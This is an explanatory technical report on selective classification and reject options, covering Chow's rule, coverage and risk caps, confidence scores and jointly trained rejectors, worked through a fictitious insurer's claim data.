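# When an AI system should abstain: reject options, selective prediction and conformal methods

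## What does it mean for a classifier to decline to answer?

Classification with a reject option is a machine learning technique that lets a program give no answer when it would probably be wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as scanned characters into the ten digits or X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every case, even when the evidence is weak. The reject option adds another output, "no answer", and the case then usually goes to a person. Engineers were studying the idea by the 1950s for machines that read characters, and it has since spread to medical diagnosis and to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers use "reject" and "abstain" for the same act.

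An insurer might use a program to classify each household claim as "covered by the policy" or "not covered". The program also gives each prediction a confidence score, such as 97% for a burst pipe with a plumber's invoice or 61% for a stained ceiling with no explanation. The insurer picks a threshold, say 90%, below which the program gives no answer. The program's decision on the burst pipe stands, and the stained ceiling goes to a claims handler. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) describe a selective classifier as having the same three parts: a classifier, a function that scores its predictions, and a threshold.

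In the early 1990s, the US standards agency NIST ran a neural network that read hand-printed digits from forms at some 10,000 characters a second, with about 96% accuracy (Garris and Wilson, 1992, *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*). The network had ten outputs, one per digit. When the strongest output fell below a fixed value, the system marked the character as unknown and a person typed it in. Garris and Wilson point out that each rejection adds typing, which the system was meant to reduce.

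### Coverage and the two error rates

The program answers case x when the confidence score s(x) is at least the threshold t, and declines otherwise.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the program answers:

coverage = P( s(x) ≥ t )

Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only:

selective risk = P( wrong, given that s(x) ≥ t )

The joint error rate is the share of all cases that are both answered and wrong:

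joint error rate = P( wrong and s(x) ≥ t ) = coverage × selective risk

The first two definitions follow *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), whose slightly more general version lets some mistakes count more than others and lets the program accept a case at random with a given probability. Traub and colleagues call the joint error rate "generalized risk". If the program answers nothing, selective risk is undefined because there are no answered cases to divide by.

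Suppose the insurer has 1,000 past claims for which it knows the right decision. The figures are fictitious, and later sections reuse them. The program's scores fall into five bands and are calibrated, so it is right on about 90% of the claims it scores at 90%. Each row below shows the result of setting the threshold at that band's score, so that the program answers claims in that band and all higher-scoring bands.

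| Band | Confidence score | Claims in band | Errors in band | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| B | 96% | 250 | 10 | 65% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| C | 90% | 150 | 15 | 80% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| D | 80% | 100 | 20 | 90% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| E | 60% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

With the threshold at 90%, the program answers 800 claims and gets 29 wrong, which is 3.6% of the answered claims and 2.9% of all claims. The 3.6% is the relevant figure for a customer who has just received an automatic decision, while the 2.9% is more useful to an insurer that budgets for wrong automatic decisions per thousand claims received. A program can lower the second figure, called the joint error rate, by answering fewer claims, and the rate is zero if it answers none. This follows from an old convention of not counting rejections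 as errors, which Highleyman (1962) used for character recognition.

Both rates are averages, so they can hide how often the classifier is wrong on the cases it starts answering when the threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 60% makes it answer every case and raises selective risk from 5.4% to 8.9%, but 40 of the 100 added answers are wrong. An insurer deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the 40% error rate on those added answers.

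Selective risk does not always rise as the threshold falls. It rises here because the bands with higher confidence have lower error rates. If band A had 20 errors instead of 4, its selective risk would be 5.0%, and adding band B would lower the figure to 4.6% (30 errors in 650 claims). The joint error rate can only rise or stay the same as the threshold falls, because accepting more answers never removes a wrong one.

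### Ambiguity, novelty and refusal

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons a prediction is likely to be wrong into two kinds.

In ambiguity rejection, a classifier abstains in regions where it cannot recover the right relation between a case and its class. Sometimes the classes overlap. A stained ceiling may come from a burst pipe, which the insurance policy covers, or from years of slow leakage, which it does not, and the two claims can read the same. More training data will not help, but a better question on the claim form might. In other regions the classes are distinct but the model is too simple to separate them, as when it can only draw straight boundaries and the true boundary is curved. More data of the same sort will not help there either. A more flexible model may, but it needs more computation and data and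 is more likely to fit chance patterns in the training set.

Novelty rejection deals with cases unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues write that such cases arise because no training set contains every situation, sensors break, conditions change over time, and some people deliberately design inputs to mislead the classifier. For the insurer, a novel case might be the first claim for a fire in a home battery. The NIST forms contain examples of both ambiguity and novelty. Some hand-printed 3s were ambiguous because they looked like 8s. In another field, the software that separated the writing into single characters split a 4 down the middle, and the network read the halves as a 6 and a 1. This case is closer to novelty, because half a 4 is not a digit.

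The distinction matters because the usual confidence score reflects only ambiguity. Many classifiers estimate the probability of each class from a case's features, but this estimate doesn't measure how common those features were in training. Logistic regression, a standard method that draws a straight boundary between two classes, gives a high score to any case far from the boundary, even if there were no training examples near that case. The battery fire could therefore be assigned to band A. To catch it, the insurer needs to measure how similar each claim is to past claims.

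One way to add such a measure is a separate filter that examines the case before the classifier runs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers typically use these filters only to detect novelty, since a filter that ignores the classifier's output has trouble learning where the classifier errs. But in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on a forecasting model's past errors. It uses only the recent values of a time series to flag hard stretches before the model makes a forecast. On data from the collection it was trained on, the filter's ranking of hard cases correlated well with the actual errors (0.71 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation dropped when they moved the filter to a different collection without retraining.

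Neither kind of rejection is the same as refusing a harmful request. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly, but it declines because of how the answer could be used. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such refusals from "epistemic abstention", which depends on whether the model has enough information to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, uses the word more widely. It examines abstention in terms of the query, the model and human values, and so includes safety refusals. A chatbot's "abstention rate" may therefore count either behaviour or both. In this report, abstaining means giving no answer because the answer might be wrong.

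Abstention is also harder to identify in a chatbot than in a classifier, because a chatbot abstains in ordinary prose instead of giving a distinct "no answer" output that can be counted. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of language models on unanswerable questions, uses a second language model as a judge. The judge is instructed to count a reply as abstention if it says "I don't know" or points out what is wrong with the question. A reply that answers the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count.

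### From character readers to language models

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, assuming that the statistics of the noise were known. In 1970 he analysed how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises, and the rule of abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting is named after him. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out how rejections change the bounds on a classifier's error. Many papers followed over the next decades, but El-Yaniv and Wiener complained in 2010 that most of them added a reject option to one particular learning method. They adopted the name "selective classification" and asked which combinations of risk and coverage any method could reach. Their answer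 covers the noise-free case, in which one of the candidate rules available to the learner is always right. In that case, a learner never makes a mistake if it answers only where all the rules consistent with its training data agree. If the number of candidates is finite, its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow, but if the candidates are all possible straight-line boundaries, an unlucky distribution of cases can force it to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, with a procedure that picks a threshold and guarantees a bound on selective risk. More recently, Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on earlier large-scale evaluations, report that even frontier language models fail to abstain reliably, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning dependably fixes this.

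### Ranking, cutting and handing over

Anyone who builds a classifier that can abstain must decide how to rank the cases, where to set the cutoff, and who handles the cases below it. These decisions are easy to confuse, but a good answer to one does little to settle the others.

The confidence score is used to rank cases, so only the order of the scores matters. If the insurer's percentages were replaced with grades from 5 down to 1, every coverage and error rate in the table would stay the same. The order also does not depend on the insurer's goal. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared three goals: to minimise total cost when each rejection has a price, to answer as many cases as possible under a cap on selective risk, and to minimise selective risk at a required coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule.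 The program ranks cases by expected loss, answers those below a cut-off and rejects those above it, and may choose at random for cases exactly at the cut-off. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they never are in practice, but it shows that the goals differ only in the cut-off.

Improving the ranking is difficult. Garris and Wilson trained a second neural network to accept or reject the first one's readings using all ten of its outputs. They expected this to work better than a plain threshold on the strongest output, but it did not. They explained that the first network had already removed nearly all the useful information from its nine losing outputs, so a better rejector would need information from before those outputs were computed.

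Where the insurer should set the cut depends on its aims. If it tolerates at most 3% errors among automatic decisions, it must stop at band B and answer 65% of claims. If its staff can handle 200 claims in every 1,000, it can stop at band C but must accept a 3.6% error rate. The ranking of claims is the same in both cases. The cut also depends on how much labelled data is available to justify it. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested several confidence scores on one image classifier and required statistical proof that no more than 5% of accepted predictions were wrong. With 1,000 labelled images for the proof, one score, a blend of three signals, allowed the system to accept about 81% of test images. With 250 labelled images, no threshold passed for the same classifier and score. This was a small experiment with one dataset and one training run, but small samples would be expected to have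 this effect. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, provides a related statistical guarantee.

Handing over, or deferral, adds a second decision-maker who also makes mistakes. With the threshold at 90%, the insurer's staff receive 200 claims, most of which the program would have decided correctly (140 right, 60 wrong). If the staff decide one claim in ten wrongly, their 20 mistakes join the program's 29, and the insurer makes 49 wrong decisions in 1,000, against 89 with no reject option. One in ten may be optimistic, because claims that are ambiguous to a program can also be ambiguous to a person. Garris and Wilson let their typists reject characters too, since some people's handwriting is illegible to everyone.

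## When is it optimal to abstain?

Staff reviews and wrong decisions both cost money. If the insurer can estimate these costs, it can use Chow's rule to work out for each claim whether the program should answer. If it can't, it can set a limit on errors or on reviews instead.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs d and a right answer costs nothing. Suppose also that the designer knows the true probability of each class, given the features of the case. Write p(x) for the probability of the likeliest class for case x. If the program answers, it should name that class, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − p(x). The expected costs are:

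cost of answering = 1 − p(x)

cost of rejecting = d

The program should therefore answer when 1 − p(x) ≤ d, or equivalently when p(x) ≥ 1 − d. If the two expected losses are equal, either choice is optimal. The decision on one case does not affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the total expected loss.

Abstaining is never optimal if d is high enough. With two classes, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a program should never abstain if d is above 0.5. With ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, the limit is 0.9. An exam that gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank one sets d at 1, so a language model should always guess on it.

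Chow's 1957 paper presents the rule as a design for a character-reading machine. Each character has a channel whose output is larger the better that character explains the signal and the more common it is. An extra channel adds up these outputs and multiplies the sum by a constant between 0 and 1, which is 1 − d with the costs above. The machine picks the channel with the largest output and rejects the character if that is the extra channel.

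Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer £100 and a review costs £15, so that d is 0.15 and the program should answer at 85% confidence or more. An automatic decision has an expected cost of £1 in band A, £4 in B, £10 in C, £20 in D and £40 in E. Only the first three are below £15. The totals for the 1,000 claims confirm that the insurer should stop at band C:

| Bands answered | Wrong decisions | Reviews | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
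|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | £0 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| A | 4 | 600 | £400 | £9,000 | £9,400 |
| A and B | 14 | 350 | £1,400 | £5,250 | £6,650 |
| A to C | 29 | 200 | £2,900 | £3,000 | £5,900 |
| A to D | 49 | 100 | £4,900 | £1,500 | £6,400 |
| A to E | 89 | 0 | £8,900 | £0 | £8,900 |

These totals assume that the reviewer makes no errors. If the reviewer decided one claim in ten wrongly, each review would cost £25 on average, and the program should answer band D as well.

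The rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. Once the designer knows that a class has a probability above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the figure is 0.88 or 0.96. A method can therefore learn which side of the threshold a case falls on without estimating the probability.

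### Setting a limit instead of a cost

The insurer may find it easier to set a limit than to put a price on a mistake. It can do so in two ways. It can cap the error rate among automatic decisions at some level λ and answer as many claims as the cap allows:

maximise coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ λ

Or it can require the program to answer at least a share ω of claims, with as few errors as possible:

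minimise selective risk, subject to coverage ≥ ω

Franc and colleagues trace both versions to Pietraszek (2005) and call them the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends the bounded-abstention model when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process the rejected cases.

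Franc and colleagues prove that these limits lead to the same kind of rule as a stated penalty. Their proof deals first with the answers and then with the choice of which cases to answer.

If any rule keeps answering the same cases but changes each answer to the class with the lowest expected loss, its coverage stays the same and its selective risk cannot rise. The best classifier without a reject option is therefore also the best classifier to use with one, under either limit.

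It remains to choose which cases to answer. Write r(x) for the expected loss from answering case x, which Franc and colleagues call the conditional risk. When all errors cost the same, r(x) is simply the probability of error. Suppose a program answers ten claims with a 20% risk and rejects ten with a 10% risk. If it swapped them, coverage would stay the same and selective risk would fall, so the original rule can't have been the best one under a floor on coverage. It can't have been the best under a cap either, because the swap brings selective risk below the cap and makes room for more answers. In both versions the program must start with the lowest-risk cases and work upwards until it reaches a cut-off α:

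answer if r(x) < α

answer with probability ν if r(x) = α

reject if r(x) > α

With a stated rejection cost, α equals that cost and ν can be any value from 0 to 1. With a floor on coverage, α is the risk level at which the program reaches the required coverage. With a cap on the average error rate, α is the risk level at which that rate reaches the cap.

Chow had already proved in 1957 that the same rule gives the fewest errors for a fixed rejection rate when all errors count equally, but he assumed that some threshold would produce exactly that rate. Franc and colleagues allow any loss and use the probability ν to handle ties at the threshold.

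Ties matter for the insurer because its program gives only five different scores. If it caps selective risk at 5%, the 400 claims in band A could contain 20 errors, but they contain only 4, which leaves 16 to spare. Band B adds 2.5 spare errors. Band C has a 10% error rate and uses up 7.5, leaving 11. Each claim in band D has a 20% chance of error, 15 percentage points above the cap, so it uses up 0.15 of a spare error. The remaining 11 are enough for about 73 of the 100 claims in band D. The program answers those and all of A to C, for a coverage of about 87%, and makes about 44 errors in 873 answers, which is 5%.

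If the program had to answer all or none of the claims in each band, it would stop at band C with a coverage of 80%. The proof only fixes the share of tied claims that the program answers, so the insurer could choose them by the last digit of the claim number instead of at random, as long as the digit is unrelated to the chance of error. If the scores varied continuously, there would be practically no ties and no need to randomise.

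A floor on coverage works the same way. If the insurer wants the program to answer at least 85% of claims, the program answers A to C and half of D, and its selective risk is 4.6%.

### Risky cases under a safe average

Under the 5% cap, the program answers 73 claims that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. In general, answering cases with a risk below the cap lowers the average error rate, which leaves room for some cases with a risk above it. Coverage is highest when the program answers as many of these riskier cases as the cap allows. The cut-off for a single case is therefore never below the cap, and it is usually higher.

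Whether this is acceptable depends on whom the errors harm. If each wrong decision costs the insurer £100 and harms nobody else, only the total number of errors matters. But that insurer knows its costs and would do better with Chow's rule. If a review costs £15, answering those 73 claims instead of reviewing them raises the total bill from £5,900 to about £6,270. If the errors harm customers, the cap spreads the risk unevenly. Someone with a stained ceiling may face a one-in-five chance of a wrong decision because other people's burst pipes were easy to decide.

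The cut-off also depends on how many easy cases come in. Suppose a cold winter brings 400 more claims for band A and nothing else changes. The insurer now has 27 errors to spare after band C. Band D uses up 15 of them, and the remaining 12 let the program answer about 34 claims from band E, where 40% of its decisions are wrong. Selective risk is still 5%. The 34 claims themselves have not changed, and Chow's rule with fixed costs would still send them all to a person.

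For decisions about people, a cap on the average risk is hard to defend on its own, so the insurer could also limit the risk of each answered claim. With a limit of 5% per claim, the program would answer only bands A and B, with a coverage of 65% and a selective risk of 2.2%. A limit of 15% would add band C. This protection depends on how well the scores separate claims by risk. The 20% in band D, for example, is an average, and some claims in the band may be much riskier than others.

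### One threshold or several

The result of Franc and colleagues is about a threshold on expected loss. This is equivalent to a threshold on confidence when all errors have the same loss, as in the insurer's table, but a single confidence threshold is no longer optimal when the losses differ.

Suppose that wrongly paying a claim costs £100 but wrongly refusing one costs £300, because refused customers complain and appeal. A review still costs £15. The program should pay a claim without review if the chance that it is not covered is at most 15% (£15 out of £100). It should refuse a claim without review only if the chance that it is covered is at most 5% (£15 out of £300). The insurer therefore needs a confidence threshold of 85% for "covered" and 95% for "not covered". At 90% confidence, the program should pay a claim classified as covered but send a claim classified as not covered to a reviewer.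 Both thresholds come from the same rule, which is to call for a review when the expected cost of deciding without one is more than £15.

Chow's 1957 paper allows for such differences because reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. For two classes, designers can also find the pair of thresholds from a ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. They choose the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) shows that this method is equivalent in theory to Chow's rule with general costs. When the costs are unknown, the paper proposes limits on two reject rates instead.

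The cost of a review may vary too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case x has its own rejection cost c(x), so that the program rejects when the likeliest class has a probability of at most 1 − c(x). If a claims handler can check a broken window from a photograph for £8, the program should pass on the claim even at 90% confidence, since an automatic decision has an expected cost of £10. If a review requires a £25 visit to the house, the program should decide the claim itself at 80% confidence. (Both figures assume that every wrong decision costs £100.)

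Several thresholds can also help when all the costs are equal but the estimated probabilities are wrong. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, illustrate this with two overlapping classes. Where the classes overlap, the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. With a single threshold, the program accepts some cases of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second corrects both.

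The insurer could have the same problem. Suppose the program is right only 80% of the time when it predicts "covered" with 90% confidence, but 90% of the time when it predicts "not covered" with 80% confidence. If a review costs £15 and an error costs £100, a person should review the first group but not the second. No single confidence threshold can do this, because the first group has the higher confidence.

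Fumera and colleagues state that, for any rejection rate, some set of class-specific thresholds gives accuracy at least as high as a single threshold does. This follows trivially, because the class thresholds can all be set to the same value. The practical questions are how much accuracy separate thresholds add and whether a designer can find the right values. Their search method starts with no rejections, repeatedly raises the threshold that adds the most accuracy per extra rejection, and stops at a preset rejection limit. It does not always find the best combination.

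Fumera and colleagues tested the method on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Classifiers used six optical and nine radar measurements to label each pixel as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a pixel by the most similar training examples, the class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. The results for a neural network were similar. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit a particular test set more closely than one can, so the comparison favours their method. The experiment shows that better thresholds existed for those pixels, but not whether they could have been found in advance.

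Class-specific thresholds help if the program is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. But if it is overconfident about some "covered" claims and underconfident about others, a single threshold for that class can't correct both errors.

Wrong probabilities can also make the error rate look lower than it is. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that under the optimal rule the error rate can be calculated from how often the program rejects at each threshold. The insurer could therefore predict all 89 errors (4 in band A, 10 in B, 15 in C, 20 in D and 40 in E) from the scores, without checking any decisions. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, tried this in simulations where they estimated the class distributions from samples, and the predicted error rate was far below the real one. They also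 calculated how much data a classifier needs to come reasonably close to the optimal trade-off between errors and rejections. For two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, their rule of thumb was at least ten training examples per class for every measured feature.

### If nobody can state the costs

A common objection to Chow's rule is that nobody can put a number on the harm an error does. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different units. A wrongly refused insurance claim may leave a family with a damaged roof, while sending the claim for review takes twenty minutes of a claims handler's time. This is one reason to set a cap on the error rate among the cases the system decides, or a floor on the share of cases it decides, instead.

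But anyone who sets a threshold puts a relative price on errors, whether or not they mean to. Chow's 1957 paper contains the formula that links the two:

threshold = (cost of error − cost of rejection) / (cost of error − cost of correct answer)

If correct answers incur no loss, a threshold of 90% is optimal only if an error is as bad as 10 reviews. A threshold of 80% implies that an error is as bad as 5 reviews, and a threshold of 99% implies 100. A manager who can't put a figure on the harm from a wrong refusal may still be able to say whether avoiding one is worth 100 reviews.

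When a review costs £15, stopping at band C is the best policy for any error cost between £75 and £150. A manager who is sure that the cost lies in that range doesn't need an exact figure.

A cap also implies how many reviews an error is worth, but that number changes with the mix of claims. Under the 5% cap, the cut-off falls in band D, where the risk is 20%, so the insurer is treating an error as equal to 5 reviews. After the cold winter, the cut-off falls in band E and an error is worth only 2.5 reviews, although wrong decisions harm customers just as much as before. The objection about costs is therefore a weak reason to prefer a cap, because the insurer still has to weigh errors against reviews, and under a cap the result depends partly on how many claims are easy.

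A floor on coverage is easier to justify, because a staff shortage is a matter of fact rather than an opinion about errors. If the office can review only 100 claims in every 1,000, the program has to answer band D however bad its mistakes are. The insurer can still use the implied price to work out what more staff would be worth. Each extra review would take a claim out of band D and save an expected £20 in errors, so at £15 a review the insurer should pay for more. Once staff can handle 200 claims, the next claim reviewed would come from band C and save only £10, less than the cost of the review.

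## Where does the confidence score come from, and what makes it good?

Chow's rule and the limits on errors or reviews all need a score that separates risky cases from safe ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual sources. Some scores measure how uncertain a prediction is, some come from a function trained to score predictions, and others indicate whether a case resembles the training data.

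### Scores from a trained classifier

The standard choice is the highest softmax probability. The last layer of a neural network gives each class j a number z_j, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The program picks the class with the highest probability and uses that probability as its confidence. If the insurer's network gives a burst pipe a logit of 2.0 for "covered" and −1.5 for "not covered", the probability of "covered" is 97%. This score needs no extra computation, but nothing guarantees that the probabilities are right for new cases.

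The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. With two classes, it ranks cases in the same order as the highest probability, because the two probabilities always add up to 1. With ten digits, the orders can differ. Suppose a network gives one character 50% for 3 and 48% for 8, and another 45% for 7 and about 6% for each other digit. The first character has the higher highest probability, but the second has the larger margin. The margin can be the better guide to errors only if the probabilities are wrong. If they are right, the highest probability is the better guide, since the chance of error is 50% for the first character and 55% for the second.

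A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. A single network may score a claim at 99% partly because of where its training started. If five networks score the claim at 99%, 98%, 97%, 60% and 55%, the average is 82%, and the claim ranks below one that all five score at 85%. The insurer has to train and run five networks instead of one.

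A method that needs less computation uses checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes it as monitoring how the model evolves. If the checkpoints keep disagreeing about a case, that case gets a low confidence score. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) reports that this method matches the best existing ones and doesn't require training an ensemble, although every checkpoint still has to process each new case. He also reports that it still works well under differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's record. Many other scores get worse under that noise.

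All these scores can miss novel cases such as the insurer's first battery fire. A distance score can catch them because it measures how far a case is from the nearest training examples, often using the network's internal features. But it would rate a stained ceiling as safe if the case was close to hundreds of past stained ceilings, even if some of those were covered and others weren't. An insurer that expects both novel and ambiguous cases needs both kinds of score.

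*How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) uses "post-hoc" for methods that replace a classifier's confidence score without retraining or changing the classifier. The insurer could try the softmax, margin and distance scores this way on its existing program.

### Rejectors trained with the classifier

A designer can also train the classifier and the rejector together. The natural goal is to minimise Chow's cost, which is 1 for a wrong answer, d for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. But a tiny adjustment to a classifier usually changes none of its decisions, so the cost stays the same and the designer can't use it to tell which adjustments would help. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) notes that minimising this cost directly is computationally hard for most kinds of classifier. Designers therefore use a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and never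 lower than Chow's cost.

Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed an influential surrogate for two classes in *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss* (2008). The classifier gives each case a score h, whose sign determines the class, and the program abstains when h is close to 0. Let y be +1 or −1 for the true class, and let z = y × h, which is positive when the sign is right. Their double hinge loss is:

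1 − z(1 − d)/d if z < 0

1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1

0 if z ≥ 1

This works because training favours the score with the lower expected loss. A score of 0 always gives a loss of 1. A score of +1 gives no loss if the claim is covered and a loss of 1/d if it is not, so its expected loss is (1 − p)/d, where p is the probability that the claim is covered. With d at 0.15, that is 0.67 for a claim with a 90% chance of being covered, so training favours a score of +1. For a claim with an 80% chance it is 1.33, so training favours a score of 0, which means rejection. The two losses are equal when 1 − p = d, which is Chow's threshold.

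Cortes and colleagues object that this kind of rejector can reject only cases near the classifier's boundary. The riskiest cases are always there when the classifier uses the true probabilities, but they may be elsewhere when it is a simple one. Suppose the insurer's program decides leak claims by the age of the pipe alone, covering leaks from pipes under 20 years old, and its confidence grows with the distance from 20 years. If the risky claims are for pipes over 50 years old, because the form omits past repairs, the program can abstain on them only if it also abstains on every claim for a newer pipe.

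Their solution is to train a separate function r(x) and answer only when it is positive. One of their surrogate losses is:

max( 1 + (r − y × h)/2, d × (1 − r/(1 − 2d)), 0 )

The first expression is large when the program accepts a case and gets it wrong, and the second is large when it rejects a case. Cortes and colleagues prove that minimising this loss over all possible pairs of h and r gives the same decisions as Chow's rule. Real programs search a limited set of functions, and the paper proves consistency for such a set only when it contains a classifier that is always right and never rejects, which would make a reject option unnecessary.

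They compared the method with the double hinge loss on seven small public datasets. With a rejection cost of 0.25, the average cost per case fell from 0.158 to 0.043 on the "skin" dataset and from 0.241 to 0.171 on "pima". The improvement was statistically significant on five of the seven datasets. On "liver", the new method rejected 98% of cases, for an average cost of 0.248, compared with 0.25 for rejecting every case.

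The two methods rejected different shares of cases, so Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the older method's threshold until the shares matched. On the skin data, with about 5% of cases rejected, the older method made errors on 13.5% of cases and the new one on 3.0%. The researchers call these error rates on the non-rejected cases, but the rates match their cost figures only if they are shares of all cases, or joint error rates. The comparison between the methods is still fair.

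Two methods from 2019 apply joint training to deep networks. SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, adds an output g(x) between 0 and 1 that determines how much each training case counts. The designer chooses a target coverage ω, and the main part of the loss is:

Σ g(x) × loss(x) / Σ g(x) + λ × max(0, ω − average g)²

The loss includes a penalty, with strength λ, that applies when the average of g falls below the target. Without this penalty, the network could lower its loss by counting only its easiest cases. SelectiveNet also has an auxiliary output trained on every case, so the network still learns from cases it would reject.

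Deep Gamblers, by Liu and colleagues, treats each prediction as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 between the classes and an extra "abstain" output. Money on the right class is multiplied by a payoff o, money on a wrong class is lost, and money on "abstain" comes back unchanged. The loss is the negative logarithm of what the network has left:

−log( o × stake on the true class + stake on "abstain" )

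With a payoff of 1.25, betting on a class makes sense only if its probability is above 1/1.25, or 80%. A well-trained network would put its whole stake on "abstain" for a claim in band E, where the likelier class has a probability of 60%.

### What each design can detect

Hendrickx and colleagues group rejectors by how they share information with the classifier. A separate rejector filters cases before they reach the classifier. It works with any classifier and saves computing time because the classifier doesn't process the cases it rejects. It can reject the battery fire but will usually accept the stained ceiling.

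A dependent rejector, such as a softmax threshold, uses the classifier's output to decide when to abstain. It can catch the stained ceiling, and a designer can add it to a finished program. But it is only as good as the score it uses, so it may miss the battery fire.

An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, as in SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. It can learn to reject any kind of case that was hard during training, even one far from the class boundary, such as the claims for old pipes. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that building one takes detailed knowledge of the classifier and may require a new training algorithm. Joint training does not solve the problem of novelty either, because the insurer's past claims include no battery fires.

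### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier's ranking with a perfect one, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy a when it answers everything, a perfect ordering would give this accuracy at coverage c:

1 if c ≤ a

a / c if c > a

The insurer's program is right on 911 of the 1,000 claims. At 80% coverage with a perfect ordering, it would answer 800 of those 911, for 100% accuracy. It actually gets 771 of its 800 answers right, or 96.4%, so the gap is 3.6 percentage points. At 95% coverage, even a perfect ordering would include 39 wrong answers and reach only 95.9%, against 92.7% for the program. At full coverage the gap is zero because the program answers every claim, whatever the order.

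A real score may have no way of closing this gap. A perfect ordering depends on knowing which stained ceilings will turn out to be covered, and the claim form may not contain that information. Rabanser and Papernot therefore trace the gap to several sources, and they state that it is at most the sum of these terms:

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the answered cases.
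- Model capacity is the extra error on those cases because the actual classifier is worse than the best possible one.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong cases. It compares the answered cases with an equal number that have the lowest true risk.
- Sample size adds a term proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n) when the gap is measured on n test cases, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
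- A final term covers imperfect training and shift, meaning data that differ from the training data.

Suppose the claim form records whether the customer sent a dated photograph, but the program ignores this. In band C, the 100 claims with a photograph contain 2 errors and the 50 without contain 13. In band D, the 50 with a photograph contain no errors and the 50 without contain 20. Nothing else on the form helps predict errors. If the program answered the 50 photographed claims in band D instead of the 50 unphotographed ones in band C, coverage would stay at 80% and errors would fall from 29 to 16. The ranking error is therefore 13 in 800, or 1.6 percentage points.

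Rabanser and Papernot call their formula an "error budget", but the sum of its terms is only an upper limit on the gap. In this example, label noise is 3.6 points and ranking error is 1.6, for a total of 5.2 points against a gap of 3.6. The total exceeds the gap because the noise term is an average over the claims that the program actually answers, so it already includes the 13 errors caused by bad ranking.

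The paper's formula for model capacity also contains a mistake. With two classes, it gives zero for any classifier that always predicts class 1, however often that prediction is wrong. If every case has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1, such a classifier is 70 points below the bound at 30% coverage, but the paper's terms allow for a gap of only 30. Measuring capacity as extra error over the best possible classifier, as in the list above, repairs the bound.

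The sample-size term can be large. With 1,000 test cases and δ at 5%, the formula in the proof allows each estimated average to be off by about 4.9 points, which is more than the insurer's whole gap. This is a worst case, and halving it requires four times as many test cases.

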